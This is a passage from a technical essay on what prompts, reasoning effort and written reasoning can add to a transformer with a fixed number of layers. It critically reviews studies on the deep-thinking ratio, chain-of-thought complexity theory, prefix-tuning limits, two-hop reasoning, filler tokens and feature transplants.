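| MMLU | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

On AIME, raising effort from low to high added 55 points to the smaller model's score and 42 to the larger model's. Switching to the larger model added 13 points at low effort and less than one at high effort. On MMLU, raising effort and switching to the larger model each added 4 to 5.5 points. The larger model has 36 layers instead of 24 and four times as many experts (alternative feed-forward parts) in each layer, but its residual stream is no wider.

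So a prompt can easily matter more than parameter count, at least in competition mathematics. But this prompt works by making the model write more, which gives it more computation, and doesn't restrict the allowed answers or the format. Whether the deep layers also do more at higher effort is a separate question.

### How late a prediction settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured how often a model is still revising its next token in the last few layers. They apply the logit lens after every layer $l$ while the model writes token $t$. This gives a distribution $p_{t,l}$ over the vocabulary at each layer, which they compare with the final one, $p_{t,L}$, by Jensen-Shannon divergence:

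$$D_{t,l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{t,L}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{t,l}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{t,L} + p_{t,l})$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which the divergence is no greater than a threshold $g$, which they set to 0.5. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of the $T$ tokens in a response that settle late:

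$$c_t = \min\{\,l : D_{t,l} \le g\,\}, \qquad \text{DTR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil}{T}$$

With the depth fraction $\rho$ set to 0.85, a token in the 36-layer gpt-oss-120b counts as deep if it settles at layer 31 or later ($0.85 \times 36 = 30.6$). These last six layers are a much narrower band than the second half of the stack.

The threshold for calling a token "settled" is lenient. Suppose the last layer gives the token "12" all of the probability. By the formula, an earlier layer's divergence falls below 0.5 once it gives "12" a probability of about 30%, even if another token has the other 70%. A token also keeps its settling depth if the divergence later rises again. If the divergence dips to 0.45 at layer 20, climbs to 0.7 and drops below 0.5 for good at layer 33, the token counts as settled at layer 20 and isn't deep.

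Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, require the divergence to stay below the threshold from the settling layer onwards. Under this stricter rule, the same token would settle at layer 33 and count as deep. They used the same values of 0.5 and 0.85 on three reasoning models with 28, 32 and 48 layers, and found that the measure marks too many tokens as deep to be informative by itself.

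### Late revision and correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, using gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on GPQA Diamond and three sets of competition mathematics problems. They counted each gpt-oss effort level as a separate setting. For each combination, they sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

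The average correlation was 0.687, and only two of the 32 were negative. For response length in tokens, the average was -0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The best of the confidence measures, which is based on how concentrated the model's predictions are, reached 0.605.

Each of these correlations is calculated from only five points, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a typical one is weak evidence by itself. Averaging within bins also removes most of the scatter between responses, so 0.687 overstates how well the ratio predicts whether a given response is right. Still, 30 of the 32 correlations are positive, which is far more than one would expect by chance, even allowing for the many combinations that share the same weights or the same problems.

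They also used the ratio to choose between responses. For each problem they sampled 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took the majority answer. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, so they could stop generating the other half early and use about half the computation.

| Majority answer (accuracy, %) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
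| gpt-oss-120b, all 48 responses | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best half by ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, all 48 responses | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, best half by ratio | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

This test compares responses to the same problem, so the ratio's success can't come merely from telling easy problems from hard ones. The accuracy gains are small, though, and less convincing than the saving in compute. Each of the three competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and no gain on them is larger than that. The baseline varies by about as much, since the paper gives the accuracy of all 48 gpt-oss responses on AIME 2025 as 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another.

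On AIME 2025, using the ratio from the first 50 tokens gave 94.7%, compared with 92.0% from the first 100 and 94.0% from the whole response. It is odd that 50 tokens are enough, because in the paper's sample responses the model uses about that many to set up the geometry, long before it reaches anything difficult. The ratio may therefore reflect something about how a good response begins, such as an efficient way of setting out the problem, rather than how much work the model does on the hard steps.

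### Less late revision at higher effort

The most relevant result is in an appendix to the paper, where Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at all three effort levels on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, keeping the weights the same and changing only the system prompt. Accuracy rose with effort, as in OpenAI's figures, but the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens that settle only in late layers, fell.

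They tentatively suggest that higher effort spreads the work over many more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers even though the model does more computation in total. They add that a longer response lowers the ratio by increasing its denominator.

A larger denominator can't by itself explain the lower ratio. The ratio is an average over tokens, so adding more tokens like the existing ones doesn't lower it. It falls only if the added tokens settle earlier or the whole text changes in character. The finding therefore shows that the tokens differ, though it may not show that the model is substituting longer output for deeper computation.

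The number of deep tokens can rise while their share falls. The paper includes two responses to one AIME problem, both at medium effort. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep tokens. The right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 deep tokens. If high effort makes a response several times longer and lowers the ratio by a few points, the deep layers do more late revision in total than at low effort.

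Another possibility is that the effort levels produce different kinds of text. Gupta and colleagues found that articles and other determiners become the top guess many layers earlier than nouns and verbs, so the mix of tokens alone can shift the average depth. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that gpt-oss's reasoning at lower effort contains more digits and operators and fewer phrases that propose another approach. A classifier identified the effort level from the first 64 tokens with an accuracy of 0.70.

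*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similar difference when one model answers with and without lengthy written reasoning. On simple tasks, mathematical symbols made up 15.6% of the analysed tokens with the reasoning and 22.3% without it.

A change in the mix of tokens could by itself lower the ratio by several points. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40% of digits and symbols settle late, but only 10% of other tokens do. A text with 30% digits and symbols then has a ratio of 19%, and a text with 15% has a ratio of 14.5%, even though the model processes each kind of token the same way in both. Ruling this out would require comparing the same kinds of token across effort levels, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

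Carlon and colleagues' main experiment is also relevant to the idea of a trade between depth and length, although it examined only the models' answers. They let gpt-oss finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same number of tokens and made the model answer. The lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate in all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks and two effort levels).

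Most of the lower-effort runs' advantage came from cases where they had finished and the higher-effort runs had not, so it doesn't by itself show that each token contributes more to accuracy at lower effort. With all runs stopped at 512 tokens, these cases contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to the lead. Cases where both runs were still going contributed between -1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those cases was clearly different from zero.

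If late revision made low-effort tokens more productive, unfinished low-effort reasoning should be further along than high-effort reasoning of the same length. There is little sign of that. This comparison isn't decisive, because the questions still unfinished at 512 tokens are probably harder, and finishing early may itself reflect more progress per token.

### Two trends in opposite directions

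Within one effort level, then, responses with more late revision are more often right. Across effort levels, the better prompt goes with less of it. These findings are compatible, as a small invented example shows:

| Effort | Responses with a lower ratio | Responses with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low | ratio 18%, accuracy 45% | ratio 24%, accuracy 55% |
| High | ratio 10%, accuracy 90% | ratio 16%, accuracy 95% |

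Within each row, a higher ratio goes with higher accuracy. Down the table, accuracy rises and the ratio falls, because the effort level changes both. Pooling all the responses would give a negative correlation, but that would not show that late revision is harmful. The positive correlation within a row does not show that a prompt should aim for more late revision, either.

The trends may well have different causes. Within one level, a response with a low ratio has often gone wrong and started to ramble. The wrong AIME response above, for example, is more than seven times as long as the right one and ends in a guess. When effort is set to high, the extra text includes checks and second attempts that improve the answer, and many of their tokens may be easy to predict because they repeat what the model has already written.

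Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found the same kind of reversal with another measure. They measured how far the activations move from one token to the next, giving most weight to the layers that change the residual stream most. They gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems with increasing amounts of a worked solution in the prompt: none, the first half, all of it, and all of it plus the answer.

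Accuracy rose at each step. As the prompt supplied more of the solution, the measure fell among both correct and incorrect responses, but its overall average dipped and then returned almost to its starting value, because correct responses score higher and there were now more of them. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the supplied reasoning replaces some of the model's own internal computation, which fits the drop within both groups.

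Their measure moves the other way when the model writes the reasoning itself. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised the measure, along with accuracy and length. More reasoning is therefore associated with less internal activity in gpt-oss-120b by one measure and with more in Qwen3-4B by another. Both the model and the measure differ, so we can't tell which is responsible for the difference. Hu and colleagues used a third measure and found that training on long chains of thought left effective depth about the same.

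### How much depends on the measure

Chen and colleagues' results also depend on how they compare layers. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, they repeated the correlation with accuracy using two other measures of distance from the final layer, KL divergence and cosine similarity between activations. The cosine measure does not use the logit lens.

| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
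|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | -0.698 | 0.409 |

There is a reasonable case for discounting the KL row, because KL divergence is asymmetric and, as the paper explains, can be misleadingly small when an early layer spreads its probability over many tokens. The cosine row is harder to discount. If correct answers involved more change in the late layers, one would expect that pattern in the activations too, but on HMMT it nearly disappears. As with the logit-lens ratios for Qwen2.5, the measure may reflect how late a prediction becomes ready for output rather than when the model does the computation behind it.

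The ratio's relation with accuracy also depends on the threshold. On GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss-20b at high effort, the relation was nearly flat at a threshold of 0.25 and clearly positive at 0.5 and 0.75. The depth fraction mattered less. By the paper's definition, a lower depth fraction starts the band of deep layers earlier and can only increase the ratio, but the paper contradicts this by stating that a lower fraction narrows the band and reduces the ratio.

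Chen and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes. It therefore can't be used to test whether gpt-oss-120b revises later than gpt-oss-20b. The warning also weakens the comparison of effort levels, because they are different modes.

### A setting that training put there

The effort levels differ from ordinary instructions because OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to support them. It has not published how, but Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the two usual methods. Developers can put the effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and penalise long responses more heavily under "low" than under "high", or they can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with reasoning of the desired length.

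DeepSeek V4's highest setting, for example, comes with an instruction that includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". DeepSeek also trained that mode with a longer context window and a smaller length penalty. As Raschka points out, adding the same instruction to another model's prompt would not have the same effect.

Carlon and colleagues show that an instruction about length can be weak without such training. They asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit, ranging from 512 to 16,384. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12 to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with the tightest limit and 3,925 with the loosest. The model had still encoded the limit, since a classifier could identify it from the activations at the end of the prompt with a balanced accuracy of 0.938. That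 information mostly became unreadable once the model began to reason.

A plainer instruction, to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, worked better. With the model stopped at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy still rose by 2.7 points among pairs of runs where neither had finished, so the instruction improved the reasoning as well as shortening it, even though the model had not been trained on it. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was no longer clear.

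The drop in late revision at high effort may therefore come from how OpenAI trained the effort modes rather than from prompting in general. A length penalty tied to the low-effort label could teach the model a terse style full of numbers and symbols, which would raise the ratio at low effort even if each kind of token still settled at the same layer.

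## What a prompt can and cannot add to a fixed number of layers

Setting gpt-oss to high effort worked by making the model write more, and theory helps explain why the writing matters so much. A prompt cannot add layers, so it cannot lengthen the series of steps a model goes through to produce one token. It can change what those steps compute and get the model to produce more tokens.

### How many steps fit in one pass

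Because the $L$ layers run in order, information can go through at most $L$ rounds of processing before a token comes out. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add rounds. In the terms used in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer prompt adds width but not depth.

The problems such a machine can solve belong to a complexity class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of levels can solve, however long the input. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, and some of their gates may take a majority vote. Counting how often a word occurs in a text is in this class because the work can be done in parallel. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the class does not in general include tracking an object through a long series of changes, each applied to the result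 of the last.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written steps lift this limit. Every token the model writes goes back in as input, so the next pass can start from the result of the previous one. For an input of $n$ tokens, the number of written steps matters as follows:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
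|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most problems that need very little memory, a slightly larger class |
| About $n$ | Enough to simulate any machine with a finite number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table apply to transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and slightly altered masking and normalisation. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models with finite precision.

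All of this concerns what happens as inputs grow without bound. It doesn't give the length at which a particular 28-layer model should fail.

### Following a chain of links

Suppose a prompt lists a row of lockers, each holding the key to another. Locker 7 holds the key to locker 3, locker 3 holds the key to locker 19, and so on. The task is to find which locker you reach after using $k$ keys, starting from locker 7. If the model follows one link per layer, a 28-layer model can follow at most 28 links in one pass. If it writes down each locker number as it goes, each pass needs only one look-up, and the same 28 layers can follow a chain of any length $k$ in $k$ passes.

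A single pass can follow more than one link per layer. In the first layer, every locker's position could look up the next locker's key at the same time, so that each position encodes where two links lead. In the next layer, each could look up the locker two links ahead and encode where four links lead. After $L$ layers this gives $2^L$ links. It only works if the right lockers come early enough in the prompt, because a token can read only earlier tokens. For any fixed number of layers used this way, some chains are still too long to follow.

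He and colleagues measured how much a single pass can do on a related task, where the model must give the combined result of a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. They trained small transformers on it from scratch, without written steps but with the correct running result as a training target at every position.

| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling | Rotations tracked in one pass |
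|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | about 30 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | about 110 |

The networks computed many more steps than one per layer, but each had a limit that did not rise with input length. Networks that wrote out every running result solved all lengths tested, up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Writing out only some of the running results didn't help either.

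They then described the same task in words to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full reasoning, the largest model solved 62% of four-rotation problems. Without reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model solved more than 3%.

The number of layers can't be what stopped these models, although He and colleagues present the result as agreement with their theorems. A two-layer network can track eight rotations after training, and the Qwen models are many times deeper. The Qwen models also did equally badly on two easier versions of the task that a single pass can solve in principle. Apparently they had not learned to do the task in one pass. Real models can perform far below the limit that their depth sets, so better training, and perhaps better prompts, could get more from the same layers.

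More parameters do seem to help a single pass on ordinary mathematics. In one study, He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with filler and made them answer at once. The models still got 13 to 33% right on the MATH-500 benchmark, and the largest did best. Removing the reasoning lowered each model's score by 52 to 60 points, so the larger models solved more problems without written reasoning but depended on it about as much as the smaller ones. The largest model comes from a different series from the other three, so size isn't the only difference.

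### What a prefix does to attention

Depth limits how long a computation can be. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines a separate question, whether a prompt can make the layers do a new kind of computation. The paper studies prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the text at every layer. Any text prompt in front of the input has the same effect as some prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to such prompts.

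Take one attention head and a prefix of one vector $s$. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without the prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share that the prefix takes. The shares always add up to 1, so the others shrink in proportion:

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

If "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 30% to "bowl", and the prefix takes half of the total, "salad" gets 30% and "bowl" 15%. The ratio is still two to one. The output $t_i$ of the head changes to

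$$t'_i = a_i\,W_V s + (1 - a_i)\,t_i,$$

where $W_V$ is the head's own fixed matrix. The prefix thus scales down the old output and adds a push in a direction that doesn't depend on the text. The text affects only how strong the push is. A longer prefix allows pushes in more directions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change which words attend to which.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny transformers that they trained themselves:

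- A one-layer model that could sort digits in ascending order learned to sort in descending order through full fine-tuning (85% accuracy). With prefix-tuning it scored 0%.
- A model trained on four tasks, with nothing in the input to show which one was wanted, got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one task raised its accuracy on that task to between 90 and 98%.
- A deeper model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them with a prefix, sorting the digits and adding one to each (93%). It could not learn to count how often each digit occurs (1%).

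A small update to the weights of a four-layer model taught it the counting task (92%). The update had exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix that failed, so the prefix did not fail for lack of them. These results fit Davidson and colleagues' account of task vectors, in which a signal added partway through the layers selects a computation that the later layers can already do.

However, the theorem holds only where the vectors entering a layer are the same with and without the prefix. For a text prompt, that is true only of the first layer. The prefix shifts that layer's output, which changes what enters the second layer and so changes attention there too. Petrov and colleagues work this out for a simplified pair of layers. The new attention scores contain terms that depend on the prefix and one of the two tokens, but the part that depends on both tokens together keeps its old form.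 With 80 layers and feed-forward parts in between, the effects could be much richer, so the theorem is weakest for the deep layers.

It also assumes that the prompt comes before the text. The tokens of an instruction placed after the text, such as "Answer with one word", can attend to the text and carry different information for each input. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts can do more, and how far the results of their small experiments apply to large models.

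*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) challenges their explanation. In its experiments on real language models, prefix-tuning performed badly even though it changed attention considerably. Longer prefixes changed attention more. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a change, since a prefix that takes attention away from the text alters the pattern even if the ratios within the text stay the same. But if performance can remain poor when attention changes, fixed attention is probably not the main reason prefixes fail at new tasks.

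Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar division between prompts and weights with a different argument. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that estimates which of its training tasks the input comes from, and a prompt as evidence for that estimate. On this account, a prompt can produce the best possible performance on some target tasks, while others require a change to the weights.

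### One transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved something that sounds like the opposite. There is a single transformer $\Gamma$, of fixed size, such that every computable function $\varphi$ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ for which

$$\text{readout}\big(\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot x)\big) = \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

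Here $\Gamma(\ldots)$ means everything the transformer generates until it stops, and "readout" is a simple rule that extracts the answer from that output. The same prompt works for all inputs, so the prompt can't be a list of answers.

In their proof, Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions are to move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, and halt. They write the program for $\varphi$ as the prompt and choose the transformer's weights so that it carries out the instructions. The transformer writes a record of each step and uses these records to work out the state of the tapes for the next step. A function that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine takes at most about $t \log t$ written steps.

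The construction needs exact arithmetic, attention that goes entirely to the best-matching tokens, weights built for the purpose, and the written steps.

The two theorems are compatible because they are about different transformers. Petrov and colleagues ask what a prefix can change in a model, whatever its weights. Qiu and colleagues choose weights that already let their transformer carry out instructions, the one skill it needs, so the prompt never has to give it a new way of attending. Petrov and colleagues make the same point about their own later result, in which a transformer with specially chosen weights can approximate any function when given the right prefix.

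Real language models are somewhere in between. They learn to follow many instructions during training, and when they can write out their steps, a prompt that describes a procedure can get them to do things they have never done before. We can't predict from either theorem how much new behavior a prompt can get from a given model.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts of limited length can be too short or too long. If a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on. If it is much longer than the question and answer, it outweighs the question, so questions of the same length with the same last token get the same answer. In some transformers, prompts whose length is in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that prompts have no scaling law, whereas more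 parameters and training data reliably improve a model.

That is about as close as the theory comes to comparing prompts with parameter count. But the proofs only show that some length is too long for each transformer, and don't establish whether that length is a thousand tokens or a billion.

They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind they define can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing a prompt of limited length. Their transformers spread attention over all tokens and must output the answer directly, while Qiu and colleagues' transformer can focus on single tokens and has room for intermediate steps. These differences are a better explanation of why the two results don't conflict than the one they give, that Qiu and colleagues' transformer is specially constructed, because their own proof also covers specially constructed transformers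 of the kind they define.

### Two-hop questions that run out of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the depth limit in real models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this in one pass, a model must first find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions and removed those a model could answer without one part of the prompt. They then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

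To find the layer where each fact appeared, they copied the activation at a given layer into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is at the position it was copied to. They looked for "John Lennon" at the end of "Imagine" and for "Yoko Ono" at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each fact first became readable, separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

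| Model | Layers | First fact, right / wrong | Final answer, right / wrong | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 62% |

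In every model the first fact appears before the final answer, so the two look-ups seem to happen in sequence. Biran and colleagues suggest that the models fail on some questions because the first look-up finishes too late, so the second has to happen in layers that may not store the fact it needs.

They tested this with back-patching. They ran the question once, saved the activation from a later layer, and ran the question again with that activation copied into an earlier layer at the same position. The model can then use some of its layers twice, with no new parameters. The last column shows how many failures back-patching corrected when applied at the last token. It corrected 32 to 66% of failures when applied at the end of "Imagine".

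These percentages are best cases, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some of the recoveries may be luck. Using the method in practice would require knowing which pair to choose. The timing evidence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the first fact appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in successful ones.

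Still, luck alone seems unlikely to explain how back-patching corrected a third or more of the failures. The weights held both facts, and in many cases running part of the stack a second time was enough to connect them. The model had a capability that the order of its layers kept it from using. Asking it to write "John Lennon" first would solve the same problem, because the name would then enter again at the first layer. Biran and colleagues expect prompts of that kind to work far better than back-patching.

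The answer also became readable by the middle layer in all six models. The updates that made it the top prediction came much later, at around layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Much of the deeper half again seems to turn an existing answer into output. The first fact appeared 28% of the way through the layers in the 8-billion-parameter model and 34% in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the larger model had 53 layers left for the rest of the work, compared with 23 in the smaller one.

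These models are now several generations old. A post from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports that newer models can connect two or three facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

### Repeating the question and adding filler

A prompt can also help a single pass by giving it more positions. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, included the whole prompt twice. If a prompt gives the options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. In the second copy, every token can attend to the entire prompt.

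When seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were told not to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as one would expect. The largest gain came on a custom task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties), perhaps because they often restate the question anyway.

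In an earlier test, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question and found no gain or loss. This may be because, if the question already follows the passage it refers to, the model has no new text to draw on when it processes the second copy.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) set a harder test, in which the models had to answer immediately with only a number. The table shows accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems with the plain prompt, with the problem stated five times, and with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

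| Model (accuracy, %) | Plain | Five copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

The stronger models gained 4 to 8 points from repetition, and the weaker ones gained little or nothing. Starting accuracy alone didn't determine which models improved. Claude 3 Opus started at 19.2%, the same as GPT-4o, and improved to 21.9%. A model generally had to be stronger to benefit from filler than from repetition, and filler could also lower accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, while filler lowered it to 32%.

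Surprisingly, counting to 300 helps a model with mathematics problems. Greenblatt tested whether the extra tokens only signal that the model should take care by promising Claude Opus 4.5 filler and not supplying it. Accuracy stayed at 45.8%, so the tokens themselves evidently matter. Their content seems to matter little, since dots and dummy Latin worked about as well as numbers.

Filler can help without adding depth because each extra position also runs through all the layers. To work out $(77 + 56) \times (35 - 12)$, a model could compute the sum at one position and the difference at another, then multiply them at the last token. Nobody has looked inside these models to confirm that they work this way. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), an older paper, showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, but Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it on ordinary questions. The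 ability to use filler seems to have come with stronger models.

Greenblatt also measured the gain in terms of a model's time horizon, which is how long a strong high-school competitor takes to solve problems that the model solves half the time. Once a model can use repetition at all, repeating the problem lengthens its time horizon by about 0.4 of a doubling. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt found that the time horizon without written reasoning had reached 3.5 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 and was doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem was therefore worth three to four months of progress in models. The developers of most of these models don't publish parameter counts, so nobody can convert those months into extra parameters.

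## Worked examples in a small model and a larger one

Stronger models gained from repeated questions while weaker ones did not, so a model may have to reach a certain size before a prompt can help it much. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) looked for such an effect inside two models of very different sizes. They gave both models maths problems with and without worked examples, then copied part of the activations from one run into the other. This made the right answer more probable in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

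If that holds generally, whether prompting works at all depends on model size, and it makes little sense to treat the two as alternatives. But many other explanations also fit the study's results, and newer experiments show strong prompt effects in models much smaller than the larger of these two.

### Splitting an activation into features

Because features overlap in the residual stream, any one number in it usually mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $h$ of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

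$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1,$$

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature then stands for one thing, such as a sum of money, and researchers can change it without disturbing the rest.

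### Copying features between two runs

Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B had the same training data, so they are better matched than most pairs of models. The smaller has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and the larger has 32 layers and 2,560 dimensions. Each model received GSM8K problems both alone and after three fixed examples with step-by-step solutions. Chen and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 2 on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of model and prompt type.

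For each problem, they replaced $K$ of the bare run's feature values with those from the worked-example run. They turned the mixed list back into an activation, let the remaining layers run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{bare}}(\text{answer})$$

The table shows the results when they chose the features that differed most between the two runs, for autoencoders of two sizes.

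| Features per dimension of the stream | 2.8B, two features copied | 2.8B, many features copied | 70M, lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over +2.5 | about +1.8 | about -8 |
| 8 | over +3.2 | about +2.4 | about -3 |

With natural logarithms, a gain of 2.5 makes the answer about 12 times as probable. The correct answer may still be very unlikely, since a probability of 0.001% would rise only to 0.012%. The paper gives neither starting probabilities nor accuracy.

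The abstract instead reports that the model's "confidence" improved from 1.2 to 4.3, without giving a unit. The results section uses the same numbers as an example of random features outperforming the top-ranked ones, so they may compare two ways of choosing features rather than the model with and without the transplant.

In the small model, the effect on individual problems ranged up to about 30 in either direction. The abstract reports no reliable effect, but the average decline was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the transplant did harm rather than merely failing to help.

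Copying features the other way, from the bare run into the worked-example run, had little effect in the 2.8B model. Features from the worked-example run were enough to raise the answer's probability in the bare run, but they were not necessary in the worked-example run, because its later layers could still read the examples at earlier positions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (Chen et al., 2025) also measures how easy the features are to interpret. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, averaged over 50 features per prompt type.

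| Model | With worked examples | Bare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 | -0.013 | 0.004 |

A perfect description would score 1, so even at the best of these averages, the descriptions predicted almost nothing. Neither p-value compares the two models. The prompt's effect on the score was 0.067 larger in the 2.8B model. By the paper's figures, that is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence that size matters.

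### Is there a threshold?

Chen and colleagues think the small model lacks the capacity to form the internal structures that worked examples draw on. In their July 2025 preprint, they called this "a clear scale threshold". In the published version, they use the safer phrase "a clear contrast for these two scales", but still conclude that the examples improve internal reasoning "only in sufficiently large models".

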